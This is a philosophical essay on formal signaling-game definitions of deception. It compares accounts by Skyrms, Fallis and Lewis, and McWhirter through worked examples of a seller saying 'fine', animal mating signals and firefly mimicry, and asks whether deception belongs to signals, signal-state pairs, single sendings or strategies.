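# Deceptive signals and deceptive acts: at what level signaling models define deception, and how they treat deceptions that fail

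## Signaling games and the levels at which something can be called deceptive

A signaling game is a mathematical model of communication between two parties, one of whom knows something that the other does not. The philosopher David Lewis introduced it in his 1969 book *Convention* to show how signals could acquire meanings without anyone first agreeing on them in words. Lewis looked at cases where both parties want the same outcome. When their interests conflict, the informed party may gain by leaving the other with a wrong impression. Since about 2010, several philosophers have used the model to work out what deception is, in animals as well as in people.

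Most definitions of deception in signaling models depend on how a signal shifts the probabilities of the possible facts. They leave open what the word "deceptive" describes. It could describe a word or call in itself, the use of that word in a certain kind of situation, a single utterance, or a speaker's whole way of using words. Two people can agree on every fact about a case and still disagree about whether it involves deception, because they are judging different things. Anyone who audits an AI system's outputs must also choose whether to judge a single reply or a pattern across many thousands.

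### The sender-receiver game

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a signal as an act by which a sender conveys information to influence a receiver's behavior. A signal in this sense differs from a cue, which others can read but which doesn't benefit its bearer. A deer's limp, for example, gives a wolf useful information but doesn't help the deer.

*Signals* (Skyrms 2008) describes Lewis's game as follows. Nature picks a *state* at random, a fact such as whether it is raining. The sender observes the state and sends a signal. The receiver, who cannot see the state, observes the signal and chooses an act. Each player then gets a *payoff*, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player and depends on both the state and the act. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett 2019) gives the example of a husband who phones his wife to ask whether it is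 raining where they plan to meet, and brings an umbrella if she says it is. Both do better if his choice matches the weather.

The sender's *strategy* is a rule for which signal to send in each state, and the receiver's is a rule for which act to choose after each signal. Together they make up a *strategy profile*. Either rule can involve chance. *Communication and Representation* (2020) calls a strategy *mixed* when the sender responds to a given state with one sign with probability p and with other signs the rest of the time. Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, writes each strategy as a table of probabilities and points out that these two tables, plus the probabilities of the states, are enough to calculate every other probability in the game. The most important of these for deception is the probability of a state given that the receiver has just got a certain signal.

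A strategy profile is a *Nash equilibrium*, or *equilibrium* for short, if neither side could gain by changing only its own strategy. Lewis confined his analysis to equilibria. Later authors mostly do not, because much deception may happen while senders and receivers are still adjusting to each other.

A signal in the game conveys what it does because of how senders use it, not because of any built-in meaning. Skyrms observes that if a sender and a receiver both swapped two signals in the same way, their payoffs would stay the same.

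### A seller who says "fine"

Suppose a seller offers goods that are equally likely to be sound or faulty. He knows which they are, but the buyer cannot tell by looking. The seller has two possible signals, saying "fine" and saying nothing. He always says "fine" when the goods are sound. When they are faulty, he says "fine" with probability q and otherwise says nothing. The buyer then accepts or rejects the goods.

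| | Buyer accepts | Buyer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Goods are sound | seller 1, buyer 1 | seller 0, buyer 0 |
| Goods are faulty | seller 1, buyer −2 | seller 0, buyer 0 |

The seller wants a sale in either state, but the buyer wants one only if the goods are sound. She gains 1 from a good purchase and loses 2 from a bad one. Her *prior*, the probability she initially assigns to each state, is 0.5. Accepting would give her an average payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, which is worse than the 0 she gets by walking away, so without more information she rejects.

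Her *posterior* is the probability after the signal. Bayes' rule gives it:

P(faulty | "fine") = P("fine" | faulty) × P(faulty) / P("fine")

The vertical bar means "given". The top of the fraction is q × 0.5. The bottom is the total probability of hearing "fine", which is 0.5 + 0.5q because it includes all of the sound half and a share q of the faulty half. The fraction simplifies to q / (1 + q).

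Now let q be 1/4. Out of 1,000 items, 500 are sound, and the seller says "fine" of all of them. The other 500 are faulty, and he says "fine" of 125. The buyer therefore hears "fine" 625 times, and 125 of those items are faulty, so hearing it lowers the probability that an item is faulty from 0.5 to 0.2. Accepting is now worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4, so she accepts. If the seller says nothing, she can be certain the item is faulty, and she rejects it.

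The buyer does not have to do this calculation. *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, by Fallis and Lewis (Peter Lewis, not David), assumes that the receiver plays the best response to the sender's strategy, as if she knew what it was, but adds that evolution or long experience could produce the same response. A buyer who has traded in this market for years and kept doing what worked would also accept on "fine". She can even know that one "fine" in five is false and still benefit overall from accepting. Fallis and Lewis want their account to allow for this, because a poker player can deceive an opponent who knows that bluffing is part of the game.

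Hearing "fine" raises the receiver's probability that the goods are sound from 0.5 to 0.8, which moves her closer to the truth if they are sound. If they are faulty, her probability for the true state has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, and the signal is *misleading*, meaning that it has moved her probabilities away from the truth. With only two states this is clear, since any probability the true state loses goes to the false one. With three or more, one false state can gain probability while another loses it, so it is harder to say whether the receiver has ended up further from the truth, as Fallis and Lewis discuss at length.

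The effect of "fine" on the buyer depends on the rate q. At q = 0, "fine" guarantees that the goods are sound. At q = 1, the seller says "fine" of all goods, so the buyer's posterior stays at 0.5 and even a false "fine" does not mislead her. A false "fine" can mislead her only if the seller says "fine" more often of sound goods than of faulty ones. At q = 1/2, the chance of faulty goods after "fine" is one in three and accepting is worth 0. At any higher q, she does better to reject.

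This also means that q = 1/4 is not an equilibrium. A seller with faulty goods gets 1 by saying "fine" and 0 by keeping quiet, so he gains by saying it more often, and once q passes 1/2 the buyer stops accepting. In every equilibrium of this game, she never buys anything. The q = 1/4 case is best read as a snapshot of a market that is still changing, or of one where something outside the model, perhaps the seller's conscience, keeps him from saying "fine" more often. Fallis and Lewis argue that deception can occur in such snapshots. They describe a game in which selection makes a misleading signal steadily more common until senders in a certain state always use it, at which point it stops being misleading.

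### Type, token and two levels more

Philosophers standardly distinguish between types and tokens when something can occur more than once. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, traces the distinction to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who noted in 1906 that a printed page will have about twenty "the"s on it, although in another sense English has only one word "the". Peirce called the one repeatable word a *type* and each of the twenty a *token*. Each token has a place and a time, and the type occurs wherever one of its tokens does.

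So "fine" is a signal type, and the seller's saying it on a particular Tuesday is a token of that type, or a *single sending*. "Token" and "type" also have other meanings in related fields. In work on language models, a "token" is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that the model takes in or produces, here called a "text token". Game theorists, as Skyrms and Barrett mention, use "the sender's type" for the fact the sender observes, here called the state.

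Type and token are not enough for the present purpose, because neither picks out "fine" *as said of faulty goods*. That is more specific than the word and more general than any one utterance of it. Nor does either cover the rule that the seller follows, which takes in his silences as well as his words. There are then four things one might call deceptive, and about the seller one might say:

- of a signal type: "Fine" is a deceptive word in this market.
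- of a signal-in-state pair: "Fine", said of faulty goods, is deceptive.
- of a single sending: When he said "fine" of the cracked kettle on Tuesday, the seller deceived the woman who bought it.
- of a whole strategy: Saying "fine" of everything sound and a quarter of everything faulty is a deceptive way to sell.

Someone might well accept the claim about the pair but reject the claim about the word, because the claim about the word covers the 500 sound items as well as the 125 faulty ones. The claim about the pair is still about a kind of event. It covers all 125 false reports at once, without singling out Tuesday's. Even if that kind of event is deceptive, whether each event of that kind is deceptive is a further question. It is easy to miss because "saying 'fine' of faulty goods is deceptive" sounds like a remark about each time he does it.

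Fallis and Lewis note that a mixed strategy has two readings, which complicates the claim about the strategy. Every seller may say "fine" of a quarter of his faulty goods, or three sellers in four may never do so while the fourth always does. A buyer who cannot tell the sellers apart reaches the same posterior of 0.2 either way, but on the second reading only a minority of the sellers have a deceptive strategy.

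Writers on deception define it at different levels. Fallis and Lewis work at the level of the signal-state pair, asking whether sending a particular signal in a particular state counts as deception. Martínez thinks this is too narrow. He judges the whole code, meaning the sender's and receiver's strategies taken together, and holds that "individual signals are just means to an end". Some definitions combine levels. When Artiga and Paternotte (2017) restate Skyrms's 2010 definition in *Deception*, the clause about misinformation concerns a use of a signal, while the clauses about who gains and who loses concern what happens systematically with signals of that type.

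### Deception without intention

The account so far leaves out the seller's intentions. On the traditional philosophical account, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause her to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis find that too narrow. First, it requires a false belief, but a big bet in poker can deceive an opponent without convincing her of anything, if it raises a doubt and she folds. The models therefore use probabilities instead of beliefs. Second, the traditional account requires intention. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. Biologists routinely call this deception, though nobody supposes that the firefly intends the male to believe anything. Bacteria also exchange signals, and Skyrms wanted a framework that would cover signaling "where no plausible account of mental life is available" as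 well.

The framework can do this because it assumes so little about the players. Skyrms describes a version in which the sender has an urn for each state, containing a coloured ball for each signal. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the matching signal; the receiver has an urn for each signal and draws a ball that determines the act. If the act suits the state, each player adds another ball of the colour just drawn to the urn it came from. Neither player intends anything, yet mathematicians have proved that in the simplest game, with two equally likely states and common interests, this process ends in perfect communication with probability one. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, see a drawback in this. If the players have no representations of the world, a definition of deception built from the parts of the game cannot refer to false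 representations and has to rely on probabilities, payoffs and strategies.

A false signal is not necessarily a deceptive one, and the bare model makes even falsity hard to define. In ordinary English, it is false to call a cracked kettle "fine". But the model contains only patterns of use, and by that standard "fine" means something like "sound four times in five", which is true. Skyrms and Barrett try to recover the ordinary meaning by looking only at contexts where sender and receiver have common interests. On their view, "wolf" means wolf because of the villagers who have a real wolf to report, however often the boy cries it for fun. This gives a sense in which a signal can be false, but it doesn't define deception, because honest people often say false things.

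The hardest part of defining deception without intention is distinguishing it from error, which Artiga and Paternotte require any acceptable account to do. Low-ranking tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give a predator alarm when there is no predator, which scares higher-ranking animals away from food. A capuchin can also give the alarm because it has mistaken something else for a predator. Only the first case is deception, but the call may be the same in both, the state is the same (no predator), and the other monkeys' probabilities change in the same way.

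Suppose a second seller never means to pass off faulty goods, but keeps his shelves so disorganized that he calls a quarter of the faulty goods "fine" by mistake. His q is 1/4, so the buyer's posterior is again 0.2 and she again accepts. The payoffs do not obviously distinguish the two sellers either, because the second also gains 1 from each mistake. So neither the shift in probabilities nor a gain on the occasion can separate him from the first seller.

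Fallis and Lewis reply that the gain has to be of a kind that explains why senders keep sending the misleading signal, for instance because selection or learning reinforces it. That seems right as far as it goes, though it implies, a little uncomfortably, that if the muddled seller never tidies his shelves because the muddle is so profitable, he has started to move from error towards deception without ever deciding to. Artiga and Paternotte instead look for the explanation in what the signal is for, and deny that the sender has to gain at all. On either account, we need to know something about why the signal is sent to tell the two sellers apart, and q doesn't measure that.

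### Three hard cases

Can one misleading act be deceptive by itself, or only as an instance of some pattern? A seller who has been honest for thirty years calls one faulty kettle "fine", the buyer takes it home, and the seller never does this again. His q is practically zero. Artiga and Paternotte raise a starker case, a lie told in a sentence that nobody has ever uttered before, so there is no record of its use.

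Another seller tells a buyer who knows his reputation that a faulty kettle is "fine." She ignores him, so her probabilities don't change, and she walks on. Has he deceived her, or only tried to? Would the answer change if she had believed him but walked on because she had no money with her?

When the seller with q = 1/4 says "fine", he brings the buyer closer to the truth 500 times for every 125 times he takes her further from it. Is his "fine" a deceptive signal or an honest one that he sometimes abuses, or can we answer only once we know which goods he was talking about?

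## Deception as a property of a signal sent in a state under a given strategy

Skyrms defines deception in two steps in the 2010 book *Signals*, and Fallis and Lewis quote both steps and then try to correct them. First, a signal carries *misinformation* if it moves the probability of some state in the wrong direction, either by "diminishing the probability of the state in ..." or by raising the probability of any other state. Second, misinformation counts as deception if it is "sent systematically and benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver".

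Fallis and Lewis accept the general idea that a deceptive signal misleads the receiver and benefits the sender, but they think Skyrms defined both misleading and benefit incorrectly. They agree with him that "deceptive" applies to a signal sent in a particular state by a sender with a particular strategy.

### What each clause applies to

Whether "fine" lowers the probability of the true state depends on which state is true. At q = 1/4, "fine" is misinformation when the goods are faulty and ordinary information when they are sound. The first step of the definition therefore applies to a signal paired with a state, not to the signal alone.

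The word "systematically" in Skyrms's definition implies a pattern, since one event can't be systematic, but the definition sets no minimum rate. The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* describes how a pattern could start among fireflies. The first predator to flash another species' mating signal is a mutant, and her first catch may be an accident. But the catch helps her survive and breed, and her offspring flash as she did, so the situation recurs. The definition does not settle whether the first flash was deceptive or only the later ones.

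It is harder to tell whether the benefit clause applies to a single sale or to a kind of sending. Skyrms doesn't say explicitly how to measure benefit, but according to Fallis and Lewis, he compares what each player gets with what that player would have got if the receiver had known the true state for certain. When the seller says "fine" of faulty goods at q = 1/4, he gets 1 instead of 0 and the buyer gets −2 instead of 0, so he benefits at her expense. These figures hold for every such sale, because the buyer always accepts on hearing "fine". If she accepted only nine times in ten, the seller's figure would be an average of 0.9. The clause therefore describes how saying "fine" of faulty goods turns out on average.

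Fallis and Lewis restate the view in the singular: S sends M to R, M misleads R, and S benefits from misleading R. This sounds like a definition of a single act, since it omits the word "systematically". But it still depends on a pattern of signaling, because they require the benefit to explain why senders keep sending the signal. They also drop the requirement that the receiver lose by being misled, because people tell white lies to spare someone embarrassment and because the receiver's loss doesn't explain why the sender sent the signal. Skyrms was undecided about that requirement and did not think it mattered much.

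### Why the strategy has to come in

Knowing the signal and the state is still not enough to determine whether the signal is deceptive. Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how far its use changes probabilities, and the size and direction of that change depend on when else the sender uses the signal. The table shows the effect of a false "fine" at three values of q, assuming that the buyer makes her best response.

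| q | Probability of faulty goods after "fine" | Buyer's response | Effect of "fine" said of faulty goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.2 | accepts | misleads her and gets him the sale |
| 3/5 | 0.375 | rejects | misleads her and gets him nothing |
| 1 | 0.5 | rejects | changes nothing |

The kettle, the crack and the word are the same in all three rows. Only the seller's habits differ, and they differ on occasions when this buyer may not have been present. At q = 3/5 the buyer's probability for the true state still falls, from 0.5 to 0.375, but saying "fine" no longer benefits the seller, so the benefit clause fails. At q = 1 the first step fails as well.

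The best argument for the view is that signals in a signaling game have no fixed meanings, so what "fine" conveys depends on the whole rule for using it. If meanings were fixed, we would only need to compare what the seller said with the state of the kettle. Fallis and Lewis make the same point about their own examples, where a signal that misleads in one system is merely uninformative in another because senders use it in every state. The view also keeps the advantage of needing no facts about beliefs or intentions.

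### One signal for two states

With only two states, a signal that lowers the probability of the true one clearly misleads. Fallis and Lewis use a three-state game of Skyrms's, which they call Game 1, to show that his first step goes wrong in games with more states. In their story, a female of a simple animal species is land-living (S1), amphibious (S2) or purely aquatic (S3), with equal probability. She signals which type she is, and the male chooses whether to mate on dry land (A1), in the water (A2) or on the beach (A3). The female's payoff comes first in each cell.

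| | A1: land | A2: water | A3: beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: land-living | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| S2: amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| S3: aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

If the female is aquatic, she and the male both want to go to the water. If she is land-living or amphibious, she strongly prefers the beach, while he slightly prefers the one other place that suits her kind. The beach is his safe choice when he knows that she is one of these two kinds but not which.

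In the first strategy profile, *system 1.1*, land-living and amphibious females both send M1 and aquatic females send M2. After M1, the male assigns probability 1/2 to each of S1 and S2. His expected payoff is then 8 from the beach and at most 5 from any alternative, so he goes to the beach. When an amphibious female sends M1, the probability of S1, which is false, rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so the signal is misinformation under Skyrms's first step. Had the male known her kind, she would have got 2 instead of 10, and he would have got 10 instead of 8. The signal is therefore deceptive under Skyrms's definition.

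Fallis and Lewis deny that M1 has misled the male. They compare him with someone who is shown three cups, one of which hides a ball, and who turns over the third cup and finds nothing. Her probabilities, like his, go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). She has only learned something true, but she counts as misled on Skyrms's test because the probability of the other empty cup has risen.

Skyrms's test also has trouble with sequences of evidence. Suppose S1 is true and the probabilities of S1, S2 and S3 move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) and then to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Each move raises the probability of a false state, so the test counts each as misleading. Yet together the two moves raise the probability of the true state and lower the probability of both false states.

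Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads if and only if it makes the receiver's probabilities, taken as a whole, less accurate. Philosophers disagree about how to measure accuracy, and Fallis and Lewis do not choose between the measures. One candidate, the Brier rule, assigns 1 to the true state and 0 to the others, then adds up the squared differences between these values and the receiver's probabilities, so lower scores are better. If S2 is true, M1 makes the male's probabilities more accurate by this rule, because it moves them from the prior (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which scores 0.67, to (1/2, 1/2, 0), which scores 0.5.

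*System 1.2* uses the same game with a different strategy. Land-living females send M1 with probability 7/9 and M2 with probability 2/9, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females send M3. It is as if M1 meant "I am land-living" and the amphibious females sometimes falsely claimed it.

| When the female is amphibious (S2) | P(S1) | P(S2) | P(S3) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any signal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
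| After M1 in system 1.1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After M1 in system 1.2 | 7/9 | 2/9 | 0 | 1.21 |

When an amphibious female sends M1 under system 1.2, the male's probabilities for S1, S2 and S3 change from 1/3 each to (7/9, 2/9, 0). This rules out S3, which is false, but lowers the probability of the true state, S2, from 1/3 to 2/9. Fallis and Lewis show that the loss in accuracy is greater than the gain, without relying on any one measure of accuracy. They compare both distributions with an intermediate one, (2/3, 1/3, 0). It is more accurate than (7/9, 2/9, 0) because it gives more probability to the true state and no more to either false one. But it is no more accurate than the prior, which gives the true state the same 1/3 and divides the rest evenly between the false states instead of putting it all on S1. So (7/9, 2/9, 0) is less accurate than the prior, and M1 has misled the male.

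Under both systems, the male responds to M1 by taking the amphibious female to the beach, where she gets 10 and he gets 8. An observer therefore couldn't tell from their behavior and payoffs alone whether the signal informed or misled him.

Once firefly mimicry is well established, a male *Photinus* who sees the mating flash learns that a mate or a predator is there. Both become more probable, in the same ratio as before, just as with the two remaining cups. The accuracy test therefore has an awkward consequence, which Fallis and Lewis accepted: the predator's flash misled males when the mimicry first began but no longer does. They called it sneaky but not deceptive.

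That is hard to accept of a standard example of animal deception, and Fallis and Lewis later changed their minds. Their 2021 paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, proposes a new account of a signal's propositional content, roughly what the signal means, on which the mimic does mislead. Skyrms moved in a similar direction. In 2010, in a passage quoted by Artiga and Paternotte, he insisted that the definition should rest on information and not on false content, but his later paper with Barrett classifies the flash as deceptive because of its content. Under that paper's common-interest rule, the predator's flash means "I am a receptive *Photinus*", which is false. Both revisions add content to the probabilities, and that content still comes from a pattern of use.

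### Benefit from one signal and benefit from a strategy

The benefit clause is meant to exclude signals that pass the accuracy test by accident. Fallis and Lewis use a second game to argue that Skyrms's way of measuring benefit does not exclude them. In Game 2, females are either land-living (S1) or amphibious (S2), with equal probability.

| Receiver's act | Payoffs if she is land-living (S1) | Payoffs if she is amphibious (S2) |
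|---|---|---|
| A1 | sender 12, receiver 10 | sender 4, receiver 0 |
| A2 | sender 0, receiver 0 | sender 0, receiver 10 |
| A3 | sender 12, receiver 6 | sender 12, receiver 6 |

In *system 2.1* the sender has three signals and mixes them as follows.

| Signal | Probability of sending it in S1 | Probability of sending it in S2 | P(S2) after the signal | Receiver's response | Sender's payoff in S2 |
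|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/3 | A1 | 4 |
| M2 | 0 | 3/8 | 1 | A2 | 0 |
| M3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | A3 | 12 |

Sending M1 in S2 lowers the probability of the true state from 1/2 to 1/3, so it misleads on any measure. The sender gets 4 and the receiver gets 0. If the receiver had known the state, the sender would have got 0 and the receiver 10. By Skyrms's measure, the sender has benefited at the receiver's expense.

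But she could have sent M3, which would have paid her 12 without misleading anyone. Her average payoff in S2 is 3/8 × 4 + 3/8 × 0 + 1/4 × 12 = 4.5, so M1 does worse than her usual result. Selection works against it. In the *replicator dynamics*, which Skyrms uses as a simple model of evolution, the proportion p of a behavior changes at the rate

dp/dt = p × (payoff of the behavior − average payoff)

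For M1 in S2 this is 3/8 × (4 − 4.5), or about −0.19, and the sender will send it less often over time. System 2.1 is also not an equilibrium, since the sender could gain by sending M3 more often in S2. Fallis and Lewis conclude that sending M1 in S2 may just be a mistake that the sender has not yet stopped making.

They then look for a benefit in the strategy as a whole. In system 2.1, the sender's payoff averages 8.3 over the two states. If she always revealed her kind (system 2.2), she would get 12 in S1 and 0 in S2, an average of 6. A sender who used to tell the whole truth therefore had a reason to change to system 2.1, and her misleading M1 could be deception. But if she used to send the same signal in both states (system 2.3), the receiver would have chosen A3 every time and she would have got 12, so changing to system 2.1 would have been a mistake. The verdict on M1 thus depends on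 which strategy she used before, even though the posteriors and payoffs of system 2.1 are the same in both cases.

The two levels can also disagree, because a signal can benefit the sender in one state even when her strategy as a whole does worse than telling the truth. In a footnote, Fallis and Lewis describe another strategy for Game 2, in which the sender uses M1 four times in five in S1 and half the time in S2, and M2 otherwise. The receiver answers M1 with A1 and M2 with A2. In S2, the sender gets 4 from M1 and 0 from M2, an average of 2, so selection between single signals favors M1, the misleading one. Her strategy as a whole yields only 5.8, less than the 6 she would get by telling the truth, because in S1 she sends M2 a fifth of the time and gets 0 instead of the 12 she would have got from M1.

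The level that matters should depend on what learning or selection acts on. Skyrms's draft of *Signals* compares two kinds of learner. One learns with urns, where a payoff makes only the signal just sent more likely in that state. For the other, payoffs reinforce complete strategies, which Skyrms thinks gives the learner too much help because the modeler has already done some of the work. In the footnoted example, the learner with urns would come to send the misleading signal M1 more often in S2. A learner choosing between whole strategies would abandon this strategy for an honest one, provided receivers adjusted to each strategy as the model assumes.

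At both levels, the seller at q = 1/4 gains by calling faulty goods "fine". Doing so earns him 1, against an average of 0.25 across all his faulty goods. His whole strategy earns him 0.625 per item, while being honest would earn him 0.5 and never saying anything would earn him 0. He therefore gains whatever he did before and whatever learning reinforces.

System 1.2 is less clear, although Fallis and Lewis offer it as a definite case of deception. It is an equilibrium, and the sender gets 10 in every state, whereas she would average only 4.7 if she always revealed her kind. But in S2 she also gets 10 from M2, which informs the male. She gains by keeping him unsure whether she is land-living or amphibious, and system 1.1 does that just as well without misleading him. Fallis and Lewis anticipate the objection that which of these equilibria a population reaches is an accident, and reply that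 many of the game's equilibria contain misleading signals. That makes misleading signals unsurprising in this game, but it doesn't show that the sender gains anything from the misleading itself.

Their other example, Game 3, is better. Here an amphibious female would get 10 if the male knew her kind, but she has only two signals, and neither can reveal it. Suppose she sends M1, the signal of land-living females, with probability 2/7 and otherwise shares M2 with aquatic females. M1 changes the male's probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (7/9, 2/9, 0), which misleads him as in system 1.2. She gets 5 from M1 and 2 from M2, for an average of 2.9, so selection makes M1 more common. Skyrms's definition does not count this as deception, because 5 is less than the 10 she would have got from a fully informed male. He compares her payoff with an outcome she cannot bring about, so his standard is too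 high here, whereas it was too low in Game 2.

Fallis and Lewis admit that they have no general test to replace it. They identify clear cases but leave the exact conditions unspecified, because a sender can benefit in several ways that need not occur together. Rival accounts are based instead on the signal's function, or on how one sender's use of it differs from everyone else's.

### Misleading signals in a fair arrangement

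One might ask why a signal-state pair should be called deceptive at all if that depends so heavily on the strategy. Martínez develops this objection using Game 1. At system 1.1, which suits the sender best, the average payoffs are 10 for the sender and 8.7 for the receiver. In the equilibrium that suits the receiver best, they are 4.7 and 10. Martínez constructs an arrangement exactly halfway between the two, with payoffs of 7.3 and 9.3, which a neutral designer might choose as a fair compromise.

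The compromise still contains a misleading signal. The sender uses M3 in S1 with probability 0.7 and in S2 with probability 0.3, and the receiver responds by choosing the beach. When she sends it in S2, his probability for S2, the true state, falls from 1/3 to 0.3, while his probability for S1 rises to 0.7. The signal is misleading on all three measures of accuracy that Martínez applies. It also gives her a payoff of 10 in a state where her average is 4.4, so it meets the signal-level test of benefit. Martínez finds it awkward to say that the sender is manipulating the receiver when the arrangement as a whole treats them equally.

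He does not reject Skyrms's definition, however, and his example gives no reason to. The receiver may benefit from the arrangement and still be further from the truth whenever an amphibious female sends M3. Similarly, the buyer at q = 1/4 gains on average by accepting but sometimes takes home a faulty kettle. We can identify those occasions by judging each pair of state and signal. Whether the arrangement exploits anyone is a separate question, and Martínez is right that we need the payoffs across all the signals to answer it.

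### What the view says of a single sending

On this view, a single sending is deceptive exactly when its pair of state and signal is deceptive under the sender's strategy. Whether the seller deceived when he said "fine" of the cracked kettle on Tuesday therefore depends on the kettle being faulty, how often he says "fine" of each sort of goods, and how buyers respond. At q = 1/4, saying "fine" of faulty goods is deceptive, so Tuesday's "fine" was deceptive, as were the other 124 he said of faulty goods in his thousand items. Apart from the state of the kettle, nothing about Tuesday affects the answer.

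This holds even when a particular occasion turns out unusually. If buyers accept nine times in ten, the seller's average gain of 0.9 belongs to the pair, and the sale that falls through is classified the same way as the nine that succeed. A signal sent with no pattern of use behind it can't be classified this way. Fallis and Lewis remark that a completely new signal would not change the receiver's probabilities, because it would have no meaning for her. If the seller made up a word and said it over the kettle, the buyer would still think the goods as likely to be sound as faulty, and she would walk away.

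## Deception as using a signal differently from other senders

For Fallis and Lewis, whether the seller's "fine" on Tuesday was deceptive depends on how he himself uses the word. A buyer seldom knows this, even if she knows that one "fine" in five is false across the market. The philosophers Gregory McWhirter and Peter Godfrey-Smith define deception by comparing one use of a signal with its usual use. McWhirter compares a sender with other senders. Godfrey-Smith separates the uses that keep receivers responding to a signal from the uses that would make receivers stop responding if those uses became common.

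### Misuse

McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, builds the population of senders into the definition. The receiver does not know any particular sender's strategy, so she responds to the average one. As Fallis and Lewis set out the conditions, a sender G *misuses* signal M in state S if both of these hold:

- P(S | M from G) > P(S | M from an average sender)
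- P(S′ | M from an average sender) > P(S′ | M from G), for at least one false state S′

On hearing M, someone who knew G's habits would give the true state a higher probability than someone who knew only the average habits. The second condition follows from the first because the probabilities sum to one, so if the true state gets a higher probability, some false state must get a lower one.

As Artiga and Paternotte point out, McWhirter keeps Skyrms's two payoff clauses, so misuse is deceptive only if the sender also gets more, and the receiver less, than if the receiver had known the state. "Deceptive" then applies to one sender's use of a signal in a state, so when two sellers say the same word about the same goods, only one of them may be deceptive.

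Sellers in two hypothetical markets call all good items and a quarter of faulty items "fine". In the uniform market, each seller calls a quarter of his own faulty items "fine". In the mixed market, three in four sellers never call a faulty item "fine", and the fourth calls everything "fine". If four sellers in the mixed market have 250 items each, half of them faulty, the three honest sellers say "fine" 375 times, always truthfully. The fourth says it 250 times, 125 of them falsely. Buyers hear "fine" 625 times, and 125 of those items are faulty, the same numbers as in the uniform market.

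| Market | Use of "fine" | Probability of the true state, given his "fine" | Same, given an average seller's | Misuse? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | any seller, faulty goods | 0.2 | 0.2 | no | no |
| Mixed | fourth seller, faulty goods | 0.5 | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| Mixed | fourth seller, sound goods | 0.5 | 0.8 | no | no |
| Mixed | honest seller, sound goods | 1 | 0.8 | yes | no |

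In the last row, even an honest seller misuses "fine", because his "fine" is more reliable than the average seller's and buyers who can't tell him from the others give it too little weight. This doesn't count as deception under the payoff clauses, since he would have made the same sale to a buyer who knew the goods were sound.

Fallis and Lewis object to the first row. They think senders still deceive when a whole population uses a misleading signal in the same way, as in system 1.2, even though nobody misuses it. The woman with the cracked kettle could make the same objection about the uniform market. Her seller knew about the crack, said "fine" and took her money, and the fact that all the other sellers do the same is a poor excuse.

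McWhirter accepts this consequence, writing in a passage quoted by Artiga and Paternotte that "no one is using a message in a misleading manner in a uniform population", because receivers have learned how senders use each message. But buyers in the mixed market have learned this too. They hold the same probability of 0.2 as buyers in the uniform market, accept the same goods and gain the same 250 per thousand items. If adjusting to the lies means that buyers in the uniform market are not deceived, the same should be true of buyers in the mixed market.

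A better defense is that buyers in the mixed market would gain from knowing which seller is speaking. If they could recognize the fourth seller, they would buy only from the other three, and their gain would rise from 250 to 375. In the uniform market, recognizing the seller would gain them nothing. So the concept of misuse does identify a real fact, that the fourth seller profits from being mistaken for an average one. But that mistake is about the seller, and buyers' beliefs about the kettle are equally wrong in both markets.

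The comparison also makes a seller's deceptiveness depend on how other sellers behave. Suppose a man calls a fifth of his faulty goods "fine" in a market where the average is a quarter. The probability of faulty goods given his "fine" is 0.17, below the market's 0.2, so he does not misuse the signal and none of his lies count as deceptive. If his competitors then reform until the average is a tenth, the market's figure drops to 0.09 and his lies become deceptive, although he has changed nothing. As Fallis and Lewis note, McWhirter's definition needs at least two senders, so the only seller in a town could not deceive anyone.

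Defining deception by comparison with ordinary use handles fireflies better than the accuracy test did. If we count both species as senders of the mating flash, the *Photuris* female misuses it even after males have adjusted, because her flash always comes from a predator, which is not true of mating flashes in general. But Artiga and Paternotte read McWhirter as concerned only with signals within one population, where any member can be sender or receiver, so a defender would have to extend the definition to fireflies.

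### Misuse that informs

Fallis and Lewis also argue that a sender can misuse a signal while bringing the receiver closer to the truth. Suppose M1, from an average sender, moves the receiver's probabilities for states S1, S2 and S3 from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). A rogue sender uses M1 in S1 and S2 but never in S3, so from her it would justify (1/2, 1/2, 0). When she sends it in S1, she misuses it, since 1/2 is more than 2/5. But the signal raises the receiver's probabilities for the true state S1 and the false state S2 equally, and the receiver ends up closer to the truth. Fallis and Lewis think it would be a stretch to call this deception even if she benefited.

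They do not give payoffs for this example, but those of Game 1, the mating game with land-living, amphibious and aquatic females, strengthen the objection. Suppose the rogue is a lineage of females. After M1, the male expects 6.4 from the beach and 6 from the water, so he goes to the beach. If the rogue is land-living, she gets 10 and he gets 8. Had he been fully informed, she would have got 2 and he would have got 10. This meets every clause of McWhirter's definition, yet without a signal he would have gone to the water and both would have got nothing.

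A defender could reply that the payoff clauses use the wrong benchmark, one that comes from Skyrms. We could ask what the receiver would have done had she known this sender's habits, rather than the state. The male would still have chosen the beach, so the rogue's misuse did him no harm. The kettle buyer in the mixed market would have walked away, so the fourth seller's misuse did harm her. This repair keeps the idea behind misuse and removes the counterexample, but it doesn't resolve the case of the woman in the uniform market.

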